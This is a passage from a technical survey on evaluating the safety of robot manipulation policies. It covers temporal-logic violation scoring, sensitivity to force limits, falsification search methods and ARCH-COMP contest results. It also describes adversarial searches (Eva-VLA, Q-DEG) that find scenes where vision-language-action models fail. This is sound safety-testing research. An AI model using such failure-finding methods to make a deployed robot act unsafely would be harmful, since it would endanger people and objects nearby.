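Fan and colleagues found only a weak link between how often a policy succeeds and how carefully it handles objects. Within a task suite, the rankings by success and by safety had a Kendall's τ of 0.34, where 1 means the two orders match and about 0 means they are unrelated. In the kitchens, five policies that ran from the same starting states had success rates from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe rollouts was between 48.9% and 52.0% for all five.

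The better policies may get further through the task and so have more chances to go wrong. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SafeManip* by counting those chances. They scored five policies on 50 RoboCasa-365 tasks and seven on 40 LIBERO tasks, with 50 rollouts per task. Their rules are written in LTL over finite traces, which shows whether a rollout broke a rule but not by how much. Software turns each rule into an automaton, a small set of states and the transitions between them.

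One rule requires a grasp to stay stable until the robot releases the object. The automaton for this rule starts in a waiting state and moves to a holding state when a grasp begins. A proper release returns it to waiting, and a slip sends it to a violated state that it can never leave. This design can detect a violation but can't count repeated ones, so Huang and colleagues add a recovery condition that resets the automaton once the robot regains control. Each grasp then counts as one chance for a violation, and the score is the number of violations divided by the number of chances.

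The ten rule templates needed substantial repair before they worked on real traces. An ordinary "until" fails a rollout that ends while the robot is still holding the object correctly, so the templates use a weaker version that permits this. The grasp template also accepted an object that slipped out of the gripper and landed, because the signals registered this as a release. A second rule now catches that case. The ten templates became 20 rules.

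Depending on the policy, 29 to 42% of kitchen rollouts and 3 to 27% of LIBERO rollouts broke at least one rule. On LIBERO, more successful policies tended to commit fewer violations (correlation −0.99), though with only seven policies, one weak outlier can produce much of that correlation. In the kitchens, more successful policies tended to commit more violations (correlation +0.66). Huang and colleagues take this to mean that capability and safety diverge on harder tasks, but with only five policies the result is not statistically significant.

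Their better evidence comes from one model, GR00T N1.5, trained in three ways. Its success rate tripled from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations per opportunity stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The best-trained version lost its grip less often but more often failed to get food or objects into the intended container. These results and the flat safety figures from Fan and colleagues suggest that, on kitchen tasks, training has made policies more successful but not safer.

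Adding safety instructions to the prompt did not help much either. When Huang and colleagues gave a GR00T model a long list of them in an exploratory test, success fell from 43.9% to 6.9%, while the share of rollouts with a violation fell only from 71.8% to 65.1%. Elsewhere they report success and violation rates of 54.7% and 35.5% for the same model without the instructions, so the figures from this test are comparable only with each other. Retraining looks more promising. Fan and colleagues retrained π0.5 with labels from their own benchmark and raised its share of safe rollouts on one LIBERO suite from 85.0% to 90.8%.

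### Agents that choose actions in words

In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied temporal logic to language-model agents that pick discrete actions, such as "pick up the spoon", and leave the movement to a built-in controller. They ran each task several times, merged the runs into a tree of possible futures and checked the rules on every branch. GPT-5.5, the best of the models they tested, completed the task in 67.8% of runs, was safe in 67.3% and did both in 51.7%, so about a quarter of its successful runs were unsafe. They say their method detects violations but gives no formal guarantee, since a violation may lie on a branch they never sampled.

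As an alternative to formal scoring, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 judged the runs. It labelled 95% of the safe runs correctly but misjudged nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either calling them safe or blaming the wrong part. This is a strong reason to write the rules formally, at least where a simulator supplies the facts needed to check them.

### How much depends on the limits

For the stove button from the first section, the number of violations depends heavily on the rule. With a plain limit of 140 N, OpenVLA-OFT broke the rule in 42 of its 49 successful rollouts and π0.5 in 47 of 50. Under the timed rule, which allows brief rises up to 280 N, the counts fall to 15 and 12. Sustained presses account for 14 and 9 of these, and the rest are single-step spikes above 280 N. π0.5 did worse under the plain limit and OpenVLA-OFT under the timed rule, but with about 50 rollouts each, neither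 difference is large enough to say which policy presses harder.

Both the 140 N limit and Fan and colleagues' 200 N limit are proxies taken from a standard for contact with people. A cupboard door can presumably take more force than a hand, and a wine glass less, so exceeding either limit does not show that the contact would have hurt anyone or broken anything.

Fan and colleagues reply that their thresholds are "simulator proxies", not certification limits. They took the thresholds from standards, data sheets and earlier benchmarks. They also fixed them before evaluating any policy, which answers the suspicion that they tuned the limits to get alarming numbers. That doesn't establish whether 200 N is the right limit, so they rescored the same rollouts with other limits. The table gives the average share of successful rollouts that broke a rule.

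| Limits | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit lowered to 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Original limits | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force limit raised to 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Bystander limit raised to 50 mm | 13.1% | 45.7% |
| Tilt limit raised to 30° | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| All three raised | 2.4% | 19.0% |

A limit of 140 N would give values somewhere between the first two rows. On LIBERO, very few successes break a rule under the loosest limits, so a claim that a fifth of successes are unsafe depends largely on where the limits are set. The kitchen result depends less on that choice. Nearly a fifth of successes there still broke a rule when the robot was allowed to push with 500 N, shove bystanders 5 cm and tilt a carried object by 30°.

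If a force counts as a violation only when it stays above 200 N for two control steps (0.1 seconds), force violations drop by 64% in LIBERO but only 30% in the kitchens. Under this rule, the fifteen high-scoring LIBERO policies have unsafe rates of 10 to 22%, and 26 to 46% of kitchen successes are still unsafe.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute rates depend on the limits chosen, but report that the ranking of policies stays largely stable under moderate changes. Across six such changes, the new and old rankings agreed at an average Kendall's τ of 0.84. That average somewhat overstates the stability, because in 33 of the 90 comparisons the change altered no score. Without those, the average is 0.75. Raising the force limit to 500 N changed which policy was safest in all five suites, counting new ties as changes. The rankings can be used to separate clearly better policies from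 clearly worse ones, but they are too sensitive to the limits to identify the best policy.

Another way to test a rule is to check whether people break it when they do the same task. Huang and colleagues ran their monitor on human demonstrations and found violations in 0.73% of kitchen checks, compared with 6.6% for the policies. On LIBERO the figures were 0.10% and 0.8%. A reviewer watched all 81 violations flagged in the demonstrations and confirmed every one. The comparison is a little unfair to the policies, since all the demonstrations were successes and failed rollouts break more rules, but it shows that people can usually do these tasks without breaking the rules. It does not settle the dispute over force limits, because the contact rule in *SafeManip* detects sustained forbidden contact and sets no force limit. Scoring the same demonstrations with the 140 N and 200 N clauses would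 test those limits directly.

Fan and colleagues also tested a real arm, a low-cost SO-101, in 40 attempts to put groceries in a box, and one of them labelled the videos. Of the 26 successes, four were unsafe because the item slipped or fell early but still landed in the box. In simulation, the slip clause detected no slips on LIBERO. That clause requires 2 cm of downward slip while the gripper is still touching the object, whereas the video labels counted any visible slide or early drop, so the absence of detected slips may reflect the clause's narrower definition more than the policies' grip.

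## Searching simulation for a violation

A benchmark runs a policy on scenes that its designers chose. A falsifier chooses its own scenes and uses the margin of each rollout to decide what to try next. Let θ be a list of numbers describing the conditions of a run, and let M(θ) be the trace that the policy and simulator produce under those conditions. The falsifier then tries to

minimise ρ(φ, M(θ)) over all θ in Θ

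where ρ is the trace's margin against the requirement φ, and Θ is the search space. It can stop at the first value below zero.

This formula does not include how likely the conditions are. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding any failure as a separate task from finding the most likely failure or estimating how often failures occur. A falsifier may therefore return a violation that occurs only when a lamp is somewhere nobody would put it, unless the engineer excludes such positions from the search space.

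### Describing a scene in numbers

In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use 25 numbers to describe a LIBERO tabletop scene. Six give the camera's position and orientation, three give the light's position, three give the table's colour and three give the colour of reflections. The other ten give the objects' horizontal positions, two for each object.

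Some settings of these numbers produce scenes that don't match the instruction, such as one with the bowl at the far end of the table when the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate. Zhao and colleagues repair such scenes with an optimisation step that moves the objects as little as possible to put the bowl back next to the plate. They also subtract the size of the repair from the scene's score, which steers the search away from invalid scenes.

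Friction, mass and button stiffness each take one number. Quantities that change during a run need several, usually control points, which are values at fixed moments that software joins into a continuous signal. For the simulated car in the earlier speed-limit example, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, so the search has ten dimensions. A sideways push on a robot arm could be described the same way, with three force components at each of five moments, for a total of 15 numbers.

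The spacing of control points limits what a search can find. If the points are a second apart and joined by straight lines, the search can't produce a shove lasting a tenth of a second, however long it runs. The yearly ARCH-COMP contest for falsification tools has one track where teams choose their own control points and another where the rules fix them (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*).

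To simulate a person reaching across the table, the engineer can specify the hand's position at each control point or write a behaviour rule with a few settings, such as the speed of the reach and the distance from the robot at which the person pulls back. The rule needs fewer numbers and lets the simulated person react to the robot.

Specialized languages make such scenes easier to write. *Scenic* (2020) describes a language in which a short program defines a family of scenes as a probability distribution over objects and agents. Lines beginning with "require" exclude unwanted scenes, such as traffic scenes near intersections in an example from *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021). *ProbRobScene* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2020) presents a similar language for robots handling objects on a table, where the user states only which relations must hold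 between the objects. The toolkit VerifAI, which *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) extends, draws test cases from a Scenic program and uses earlier results to choose later cases.

### When one scene gives different results

π0.5 builds its actions from random noise, so the same scene can give a margin of 20 N on one run and −5 N on the next. The formula above then has no single value to minimise, and the engineer has to choose a replacement. The average margin can hide rare violations: nine runs at 20 N and one at −5 N average 17.5 N. The lowest margin in several runs, or the share of runs that violate the rule, keeps them visible but needs repeated rollouts. Another option is to treat the random seed as part of θ, which makes every run repeatable if the software is otherwise deterministic. But neighbouring seeds have nothing in common, so the search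 cannot learn from one seed which other to try.

Zhao and colleagues run each scene four times and measure the share of runs that fail. If a policy fails in 10% of runs on some scene, there is a 66% chance that all four runs will succeed and the scene will look safe. More repeats would reduce this error, but the same budget would cover fewer scenes.

### Sampling and moving towards lower margins

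Uniform sampling draws every parameter at random from its allowed range. It needs only a verdict from each rollout, not a margin, and all the rollouts can run at once. It does badly when a violation requires an unusual combination of parameter values. If each of five parameters has to be in a particular fifth of its range, only one sample in 3,125 will qualify on average.

With wide ranges, uniform sampling can also produce too many failures. Zhao and colleagues ran each policy four times per scene and wanted scenes where it failed some but not all of those rollouts. After 800 scenes, or 3,200 rollouts, uniform sampling found an average of 179 such scenes for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST, an older model related to π0.5. Many of the sampled scenes were so unlike the training data that the policies failed every time.

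Simulated annealing starts from one scene and repeatedly tries a small random change. It keeps any change that lowers the margin, and it keeps a change that raises the margin by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). Accepting some increases lets the search leave a local minimum that contains no violation. The temperature T falls as the search goes on. At T = 10 the search accepts a rise of 5 N 61% of the time, and at T = 1 less than 1% of the time, so the temperature has to suit the units of the margin. Each step depends on the one before, so a single search cannot spread its rollouts over many machines.

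The cross-entropy method works with batches of scenes instead:

1. Choose a starting mean and standard deviation for each parameter.
2. Draw a batch of scenes from the normal distributions with those means and standard deviations, redrawing any that fall outside the search space.
3. Run the policy on every scene and compute the margins. Stop if any margin is negative.
4. Keep the scenes with the lowest margins.
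5. Replace the means and standard deviations with those of the kept scenes.
6. Go back to step 2, unless the budget has run out.

In an invented example, the falsifier may shift the stove by up to 6 cm in each direction, x cm sideways and y cm in depth. The margin is (x − 4)² + (y − 3)² − 4 newtons, but the falsifier has no access to this formula. The policy breaks the rule whenever the stove is less than 2 cm from the point (4, 3). The search starts with a mean of (0, 0) and standard deviations of 2 cm, draws six scenes per batch and keeps three.

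| First batch: x, y (cm) | Margin (N) | Second batch: x, y (cm) | Margin (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, 1 | 36 | 1.2, 0.5 | 10.1 |
| 1, 2 | 6 (kept) | 2.9, 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 0, −3 | 48 | 1.5, 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 2, 0 | 9 (kept) | 2.2, 0 | 8.2 |
| −1, −1 | 37 | 2.5, 1.8 | −0.3 |
| 3, 1 | 1 (kept) | 3.1, 1.4 | −0.6 |

The three kept scenes have a mean of (2, 1) and a standard deviation of 0.82 cm in each direction, and the second batch uses these values. Two of its scenes violate the rule, so the search ends after 12 rollouts. Uniform sampling would have needed between 11 and 12 on average, because the violating disc covers almost 9% of the area. The method therefore gains nothing in this small example, but it helps when there are more parameters, because random samples then rarely find a violation while the margins can still guide the search.

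The example also shows a weakness. The standard deviation fell from 2 cm to 0.82 cm in one step, and if the violating disc had been much further away, the search would probably have narrowed to a point before reaching it. CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, was designed to avoid this. As *BadWorld* (2026) sets out, it draws candidates from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C, where σ is an overall step size and the matrix C records which parameters should change together. The new mean is a weighted average of the best candidates:

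m(new) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_μθ_μ

Here θ₁ is the best candidate and usually has the largest weight. CMA-ES measures the spread of the kept candidates around the old mean, while cross-entropy measures it around the new one. In the first batch above, with equal weights, the spread around the old mean is 2.16 cm sideways and 1.29 cm in depth, with a correlation of 0.6, so the cloud of candidates stays wide and stretches in the direction of progress. CMA-ES blends this estimate with the previous C. It also increases σ when successive moves of the mean point the same way and reduces it when they cancel out.

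CMA-ES needs continuous parameters and enough rollouts to learn the covariance matrix C, which has 325 distinct entries for a scene with 25 parameters. It tends to converge on one failure region even when there are several.

### Fitting a model to earlier runs

When simulations are very slow, it can be worth doing more computation between them. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the margins measured so far and uses it to predict the margin of any untried scene, with an uncertainty. It then picks a scene with a good chance of a low margin. A scene predicted at 15 N, give or take 10, is a better choice than one predicted at 10 N, give or take 2, because its margin is much more likely to be negative. This works when similar scenes have similar margins and there are few parameters. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via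 Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, say that such methods scale poorly as parameters are added. A related method, Part-X, divides the search space into regions and adds probability bounds on the violations in each.

Other tools model how the system's state changes over time instead of modelling its margin. Kötz and colleagues begin with one run on a random input and train a neural network to reproduce the system's behaviour. They convert the network into an explicit formula, which an optimiser can search quickly for the input with the lowest margin, and then run that input on the real simulator. If no violation occurs, they add the new trace to the training data and repeat the process. Each cycle needs only one simulation, and the check on the real simulator removes false alarms caused by errors in the model. FReaK, a leading tool in recent contests, uses a linear model of transformed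 signals. This makes the optimisation easier, but Kötz and colleagues point out that such a model is generally inexact for nonlinear systems.

These models suit systems with a few measurable signals, such as a car's speed and engine revolutions. For a camera-driven robot, the model would also have to predict what the camera sees and how the policy responds.

Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, use a diffusion model to generate test inputs. They first train it on pairs of inputs and traces so it can generate plausible new pairs. For each requirement, DiffTilt then simulates a small first batch and trains a second network to score each pair, with higher scores for lower margins. It generates more pairs, using the score's gradient to steer every denoising step towards low margins. It then picks one candidate, runs its input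 through the real simulator and retrains the scoring network on the result. The generated trace only guides the search, so an inaccurate one cannot produce a false counterexample.

In mathematical terms, DiffTilt replaces the model's distribution p over pairs z with a tilted one:

p_β(z) = p(z) exp(βS(z)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β sets the strength of the tilt. Suppose 1% of generated pairs are failures, every failure scores 1 and every other pair scores 0. With β = 5, each failure becomes e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely relative to the rest, and the share of failures rises from 1% to 60%. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues prove that tilting raises the share of failures exactly when the average of exp(βS) is higher among failures than among other pairs, so tilting has no effect if the score is the same for both.

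The results depend heavily on the benchmark. One requirement is that five cars in a line all stay more than 7.5 units apart. DiffTilt violated it in every run, after an average of 10 to 18 simulations, compared with 110.5 for FReaK. On the car-transmission benchmark, FReaK did better throughout, and DiffTilt never violated three of the ten requirements. In six tractor-trailer scenarios, where a "violation" means successfully reaching a goal position, DiffTilt succeeded in all ten runs of each, while FReaK succeeded in only one of ten runs on two of them. But DiffTilt's search there used an objective based on the whole route to the goal, while FReaK worked from the temporal-logic formula, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the diffusion model from that of a better objective.

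The simulation counts also leave out the training data. The successful version of DiffTilt trained on 4,000 input-trace pairs for each system, whereas FReaK needed about 350 simulations on average to break all six car-following requirements. With 500 training pairs, DiffTilt broke the five-car requirement in only five or six of ten runs. The training would be worthwhile if engineers reused the model for many requirements or already had the traces.

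Khandait, Biswas and colleagues prove an advantage for reweighting inputs and traces together. They show that for deterministic systems their method amounts to reweighting the inputs, and they leave random systems to future work. The advantage may not carry over to random policies, because a falsifier controls only the input. If a scene causes a violation in 10% of runs, reweighting the generated traces can't make the real policy fail there more often.

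### Choosing inputs as the run unfolds

The methods described so far fix every input before the rollout starts. In *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, Ernst, Sedwards and colleagues (2018) build the input one segment at a time, as a path through a tree. Each segment holds the inputs constant. The search at first favours long segments with inputs at the extremes of the allowed range, then gradually tries halves, quarters and finer values as the coarse choices run out.

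After each segment, the algorithm checks whether the verdict is already certain. For the stove rule, one reading above 280 N is enough to establish a violation. If a violation has become impossible, the algorithm abandons that path. Ernst and colleagues also note that a search can save the simulator's state at each branch and try a new ending without rerunning the beginning. With a VLA, it would have to save any internal state of the policy too. The tree helps with disturbances over time but helps little when all the parameters are fixed at the start, like the stove's position. It also grows quickly, from 4 possible segments at the coarsest level to 4,352 at level ten with two inputs.

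Reinforcement learning can train an adversary, a second policy that chooses disturbances at each step and earns reward for pushing the robot towards a violation. Adaptive stress testing, as described in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020), also considers the probability of each disturbance in order to find the most likely failure. An adversary can react to the robot, which makes it a natural choice for simulating other people. But it has to learn from rollouts, and if the only reward is the margin at the end, that reward gives little information about which of its hundred actions mattered. It may also settle on one strategy and repeat it.

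### Language models as the search method

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model to propose the inputs. Their prompt includes the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent attempts, each with its margin, some of its output values, and the moment that determined the margin. The model proposes one new input, the simulator runs it, and the loop repeats until the margin is negative.

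With OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, this method ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements from the 2025 contest. On six of them, including the speed limit from the earlier car example, it found a violation with its first simulation in all ten runs. A numerical optimiser has no information before its first simulation, but a model that reads the words "throttle" and "brake" can propose full throttle and no braking.

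In a test with the smaller GPT-5 nano, the model needed 1.4 simulations on average to break the speed rule and never failed when it had the formula and signal names, compared with 25.2 simulations and failure in one run out of ten without them. Some of this difference could come from recall, since the transmission benchmark has been public for about a decade. Testing the method on a new system with equally clear names would help show how much.

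The method did worse where the names were less informative. On a neural-network controller for a levitating magnet, it succeeded in one run out of ten with a budget of 100 simulations, while uniform sampling succeeded in all ten with a budget of 1,500. It was also slow, taking about 82 seconds per attempt on the transmission benchmark, but this matters less for a VLA, whose rollouts may take as long. A language model could also suggest physical setups that a numerical search would take many runs to find, such as putting the stove at the edge of the arm's reach.

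### Why the margin can mislead a search

Every method that searches by reducing the robustness margin relies on lower margins leading towards a violation. Ernst and colleagues call robustness only a heuristic because a search can get stuck at a local minimum where the margin is still above zero.

The search has no direction to follow where the margin is flat. If the arm never touches the stove, the contact force is zero throughout and the stove rule's margin is 140 N. Every scene where the policy misses the button gets the same score, whether it misses by a millimetre or half a metre. Signals with only a few values cause the same problem. Two of the transmission requirements for which DiffTilt never found a violation concern how long the car stays in a gear, and the language-model method also failed on both.

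Contact can also make the margin jump suddenly. Moving the stove by a millimetre might make the finger catch the button's rim instead of its face, raising the force from 60 N to 300 N. A model that assumes nearby scenes have similar margins will smooth over the jump, and a search guided by that model may never test the scenes beyond it.

The scale problem comes from the minimum and maximum in the robustness rules. Suppose a requirement limits contact force to 140 N and the movement of a nearby salt shaker to 0.005 metres. The margin is the smaller of the two distances to the limits, so it is 0.005 while the shaker is still. The force can rise from zero to 139.99 N without changing it. When limits are joined by "and", the margin therefore doesn't reflect changes in the signal with large values until that signal has almost reached its limit.

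The margin of an "or" or an if-then rule is the larger of its two parts' margins, so a signal measured in large numbers can hide changes in one measured in small numbers. Under one transmission requirement, if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, the car must stay below 35 miles per hour (mph) for the first 4 seconds. To break it, the falsifier has to keep the engine slow and make the car fast. If the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm and the car at 30 mph, the margin is the larger of 400 and 5. Raising the speed to 34 mph brings the car closer to a violation, but the margin is still 400.

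Dividing each margin by its limit puts the signals on a common scale. The force and shaker margins then both start at 1, and a 70 N press lowers the combined margin to 0.5. This requires a judgement about which changes count as equal, here 1.4 N of force and 0.05 mm of movement. The combined margin also still depends on minimums and maximums, so one signal can mask progress in another. In the car example, the scaled margins are 0.133 for the engine and 0.143 for the speed. Going from 30 to 34 mph lowers the combined margin only from 0.143 to 0.133, and the engine margin keeps it there even if the speed rises further.

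For requirements joined by "and", a simpler remedy is to search for a violation of each part separately, since violating one part violates the whole requirement. This divides the simulation budget among the parts, and it doesn't work for the if-then rule, where the engine and speed conditions have to occur together.

The tool ForeSee avoids comparing the signals. As Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues describe it, ForeSee computes margins only along a chosen path through the formula and treats the other parts as true or false. For example, it might compute a margin for the car's speed and only check whether the engine limit holds. It uses a tree search over the formula's structure to choose which parts to target, then uses CMA-ES to search for inputs that violate them. Some rollouts are spent on parts that yield no violation, and longer formulas have more parts to try.

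Another contest tool, CRLFal, trains a reinforcement-learning adversary with causation-based rewards. After each step, a monitor examines the trace and estimates how much the latest behaviour contributed to a violation, so the adversary gets useful feedback before the run ends. However, the tool has to evaluate the formula repeatedly during every run and train two neural networks. ATheNA lets engineers add their own score to the margin. For two of the gear requirements, its team gave the margin a weight of zero and used only hand-written scores, devised by reverse-engineering the model. Such scores help only when someone already has a good idea of where the failure is.

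### What changes when the policy is a VLA

Rollouts are much slower. At real-time speed, 3,200 rollouts of 26 seconds each would take 23 hours on one machine. Methods that work in batches, such as CMA-ES, can split the rollouts among many machines. Direct control by GPT-6 Astra is far slower, and a search with 500 runs would take nearly two months at the pace of the walking test described earlier.

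The image input is too large to search directly, since even a 256 × 256 colour image has almost 200,000 values. Most changes to individual pixels also would not match any real scene. Searching over objects, lights and cameras keeps the number of parameters small and the images consistent. Instructions are hard to search for a different reason, which is that there is no halfway point between two sentences. Zhao and colleagues keep the instruction fixed but cite a companion method, Q-DIG, which generates accurate instructions that still make a VLA fail.

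Gradients rarely help. An engineer with the network's weights can calculate how an action depends on an image, but calculating how the margin depends on the stove's position also requires differentiating through the renderer and the contact physics. Most simulators do not provide those derivatives, and they may not exist at the moment of contact.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) splits the work between two tools when a robot has a separate perception network. One tool searches for violations of an STL formula while the other analyses the neural network for inputs it gets wrong. The paper demonstrates this on an automatic braking system. A VLA goes from images to actions in one network, so it has no separate obstacle detector to analyse.

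In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used CMA-ES to attack several VLAs on LIBERO, with 10 samples in each of 50 rounds. They varied the rotation of objects, the lighting, or the position of a printed image on the table. Their score rises as the policy's actions diverge from those it takes in the normal scene, with a large bonus if the task fails. They added the bonus because different actions may do the task equally well.

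| Average failure rate of π0.5 (4% in normal scenes) | Random settings | After the CMA-ES search |
|---|---|---|
| Object rotation | 35% | 86% |
| Lighting | 5% | 12% |
| Printed image on the table | 12% | 46% |

The search clearly found worse conditions than random sampling. The rotation result is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues allowed any orientation, and some orientations may make the task impossible for any policy.

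Zhao and colleagues guard against this by giving a scene no credit if all four rollouts fail. But their search then also ignores scenes that a person could manage easily but the policy never can. Failures in those scenes are arguably the policy's most serious faults. A human demonstration in the same scene would distinguish the two cases.

Q-DEG is designed to find many kinds of failure instead of one. It takes the policy's internal activations at the start of a rollout, reduces them to two numbers and uses these to place the scene in a 100 × 100 grid. It then rewards CMA-ES for raising the failure rate in a cell, so finding a new kind of scene scores higher than repeating an old one. With four rollouts per scene, many scores are tied, so Q-DEG gives each cell a slowly rising threshold and subtracts it from the scene's failure rate. The first scene in a cell with a 75% failure rate scores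 0.75 and raises the threshold from 0 to 0.075, so an equally bad scene in the same cell then scores 0.675.

With the same budget of 3,200 rollouts, plain CMA-ES found about as many useful scenes as Q-DEG for the two weaker policies, but its scenes clustered around a few configurations. For π0.5, the hardest of the three policies to make fail, Q-DEG also found more useful scenes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the varied scenes led Q-DEG to unusual failures that a direct search would miss.

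Both groups searched for failed tasks rather than minimising a temporal-logic margin, so neither search would have counted π0.5's hard presses on the stove button as failures. An STL margin could replace the success rate in either method. For the stove rule, it would also reduce the ties, because most rollouts that reach the button would have different margins. Rollouts that miss the button would all still score 140 N.

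## How often the search succeeds

ARCH-COMP, the yearly contest for falsification tools, compares many search methods on the same simulated systems. These include the car transmission and the line of five cars from earlier examples, a fuel controller, a pacemaker and two small neural-network controllers. Eight tools took part in 2026. Developers ran their tools ten times on each requirement they attempted, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. Khandait and colleagues then checked the submitted inputs with separate software, and they also list results for uniform random sampling.

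The table shows five requirements from the track where the rules fix the input format. Each cell gives the number of runs, out of ten, that found a violation, followed in brackets by the average number of simulations in those runs. A dash means there is no result. ARIsTEO searches a fast approximate model of the system, Ψ-TaLiRo uses Bayesian optimisation, and GLLMPro gets its inputs from OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model.

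| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (AT1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Slow engine, slow car (AT6b) | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| Wide gap between cars (CC2) | 10 (12) | 10 (11) | 10 (84) | 10 (4) | 0 | 10 (1) | 10 (15) |
| Lasting gap between cars (CC4) | 0 | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (44) | 8 (523) | – | 1 (1,387) |
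| Condenser pressure (SC) | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

The speed limit is again 120 during the first 20 seconds. AT6b requires the car to stay below 50 mph for the first 8 seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds. CC2 requires the gap between the last two cars to reach 15 units at least once in every 30 seconds, and CC4 requires that gap to stay above 8 units for five consecutive seconds.

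Khandait and colleagues report results for random sampling on 22 of this track's 29 requirements. It did surprisingly well, breaking 15 of them in all ten runs. It broke AT6b every time, while ARIsTEO and Ψ-TaLiRo often used up their simulations without breaking it. It needed about 12 simulations to break CC2, which ForeSee failed to break in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each. Random sampling never broke AT1, CC4 or two of the fuel-controller requirements.

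No tool found a violation of the condenser requirement in 2026. However, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) records that FReaK found one in all ten runs, after 45 simulations on average, in the track where teams choose the shape of the input. FReaK's team did not enter in 2026.

CRLFal, the reinforcement-learning adversary, was the most consistent tool in 2026. It falsified 15 of the 16 transmission and car-following requirements in every run and the remaining one, CC4, in eight runs, although its team allowed only 100 simulations per run. The team did not enter it on any of the other systems, including the two with neural-network controllers.

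### Counting the failed runs

The averages in brackets leave out unsuccessful runs, which can make an unreliable tool look fast. For the five-car spacing requirement from the previous section, ATheNA found a violation in only three runs of ten, after an average of 47 simulations. Random sampling found a violation in six, after an average of 397.

A fairer measure is the total number of simulations divided by the number of violations found. If every failed run used its full 1,500 simulations, ATheNA needed 7 × 1,500 + 3 × 47 = 10,641 simulations to find three violations, or about 3,500 per violation. Random sampling needed about 1,400 per violation, so it was more efficient even though its successful runs took more simulations on average.

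Ψ-TaLiRo's figures are not directly comparable with the other tools' because it used 1,500 simulations across all of a system's requirements, whereas the other tools could run up to 1,500 for each requirement. Its team also submitted no new results in 2026, so the contest reused those from 2025.

### Violations in a corner of the search space

Random sampling fails on the speed limit because the violating inputs occupy a tiny corner of the search space. Even full throttle with no braking exceeds the limit by only about 0.2. In the fixed format, the throttle and brake each take four values during the first 20 seconds. If a violation required all four throttle values to be in the top tenth of their range and all four brake values in the bottom tenth, only one random input in 100 million would violate the limit.

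ATheNA's simulated annealing failed in all ten runs, even though its team had added a score that steered the search in the right direction by rewarding high throttle and low braking. GLLMPro succeeded on its first simulation every time.

That result doesn't require a language model. If each input stays at its minimum or maximum for the whole run, there are only four combinations of throttle and brake, and one of them breaks the speed limit, so trying them all would take four simulations. Experiments by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also suggest that simple guesses can find violations quickly. They gave GPT-5 nano a version of the levitating-magnet problem with numbered inputs, without signal names or the formula. It still found a violation on its first simulation in all ten runs, while FReaK had needed 192 simulations on average. ForeSee, which uses no language model, violated one of the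 fuel-controller requirements on its first simulation in every run, probably because its starting point already violated it.

GLLMPro was less impressive where extreme inputs were not enough to violate a requirement. In the fixed-format track, 19 requirements have results for both GLLMPro and random sampling. GLLMPro did better on 12 and worse on seven, ranked by successful runs and then by average number of simulations. One of the seven requires the car to stay in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. GLLMPro needed 161 simulations on average to violate this requirement, and random sampling needed 48.

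### The shape of the input

The choice of input format can matter more than the choice of search method. In the transmission benchmark's fixed format, the throttle and brake can jump to new values every five seconds. With these inputs, Ψ-TaLiRo found a violation of the 2.5-second rule for first gear in all ten runs, after about 10 simulations. In the track where teams choose the format, its team joined the control points with smooth curves, and Ψ-TaLiRo never found a violation. Random sampling also dropped from ten successful runs to one.

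In tests of a robot arm, a search method might knock the table suddenly or push it slowly. A comparison of two search methods is therefore fair only if both can produce the same disturbances.

### What the contest can and cannot show

The contest's separate check caught some false violations. FalCAuN, another entrant, reads the output only at certain moments, so it can report that a signal never reached a level when it did so between two readings. The check did not confirm some of its violations, including those of CC4. The check also rejected some good inputs. The rules required the throttle to stay below 61.2 degrees, and ARIsTEO's team had kept it just under that limit, but the file format rounded it up to exactly 61.2. Falsification of a learned policy needs the same kind of check, ideally with a second monitor, because a search will readily find inputs that the first monitor wrongly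 reports as violations.

Some teams also tuned their tools to each requirement. ATheNA's hand-written score for the first-gear rule favors throttle settings of 35%, 0% and 50%. FlexiFal's team used trial and error to find the smallest starting dataset that still led to a violation. These results show how the tools perform after an expert has prepared them, and the simulation counts may not include that preparation.

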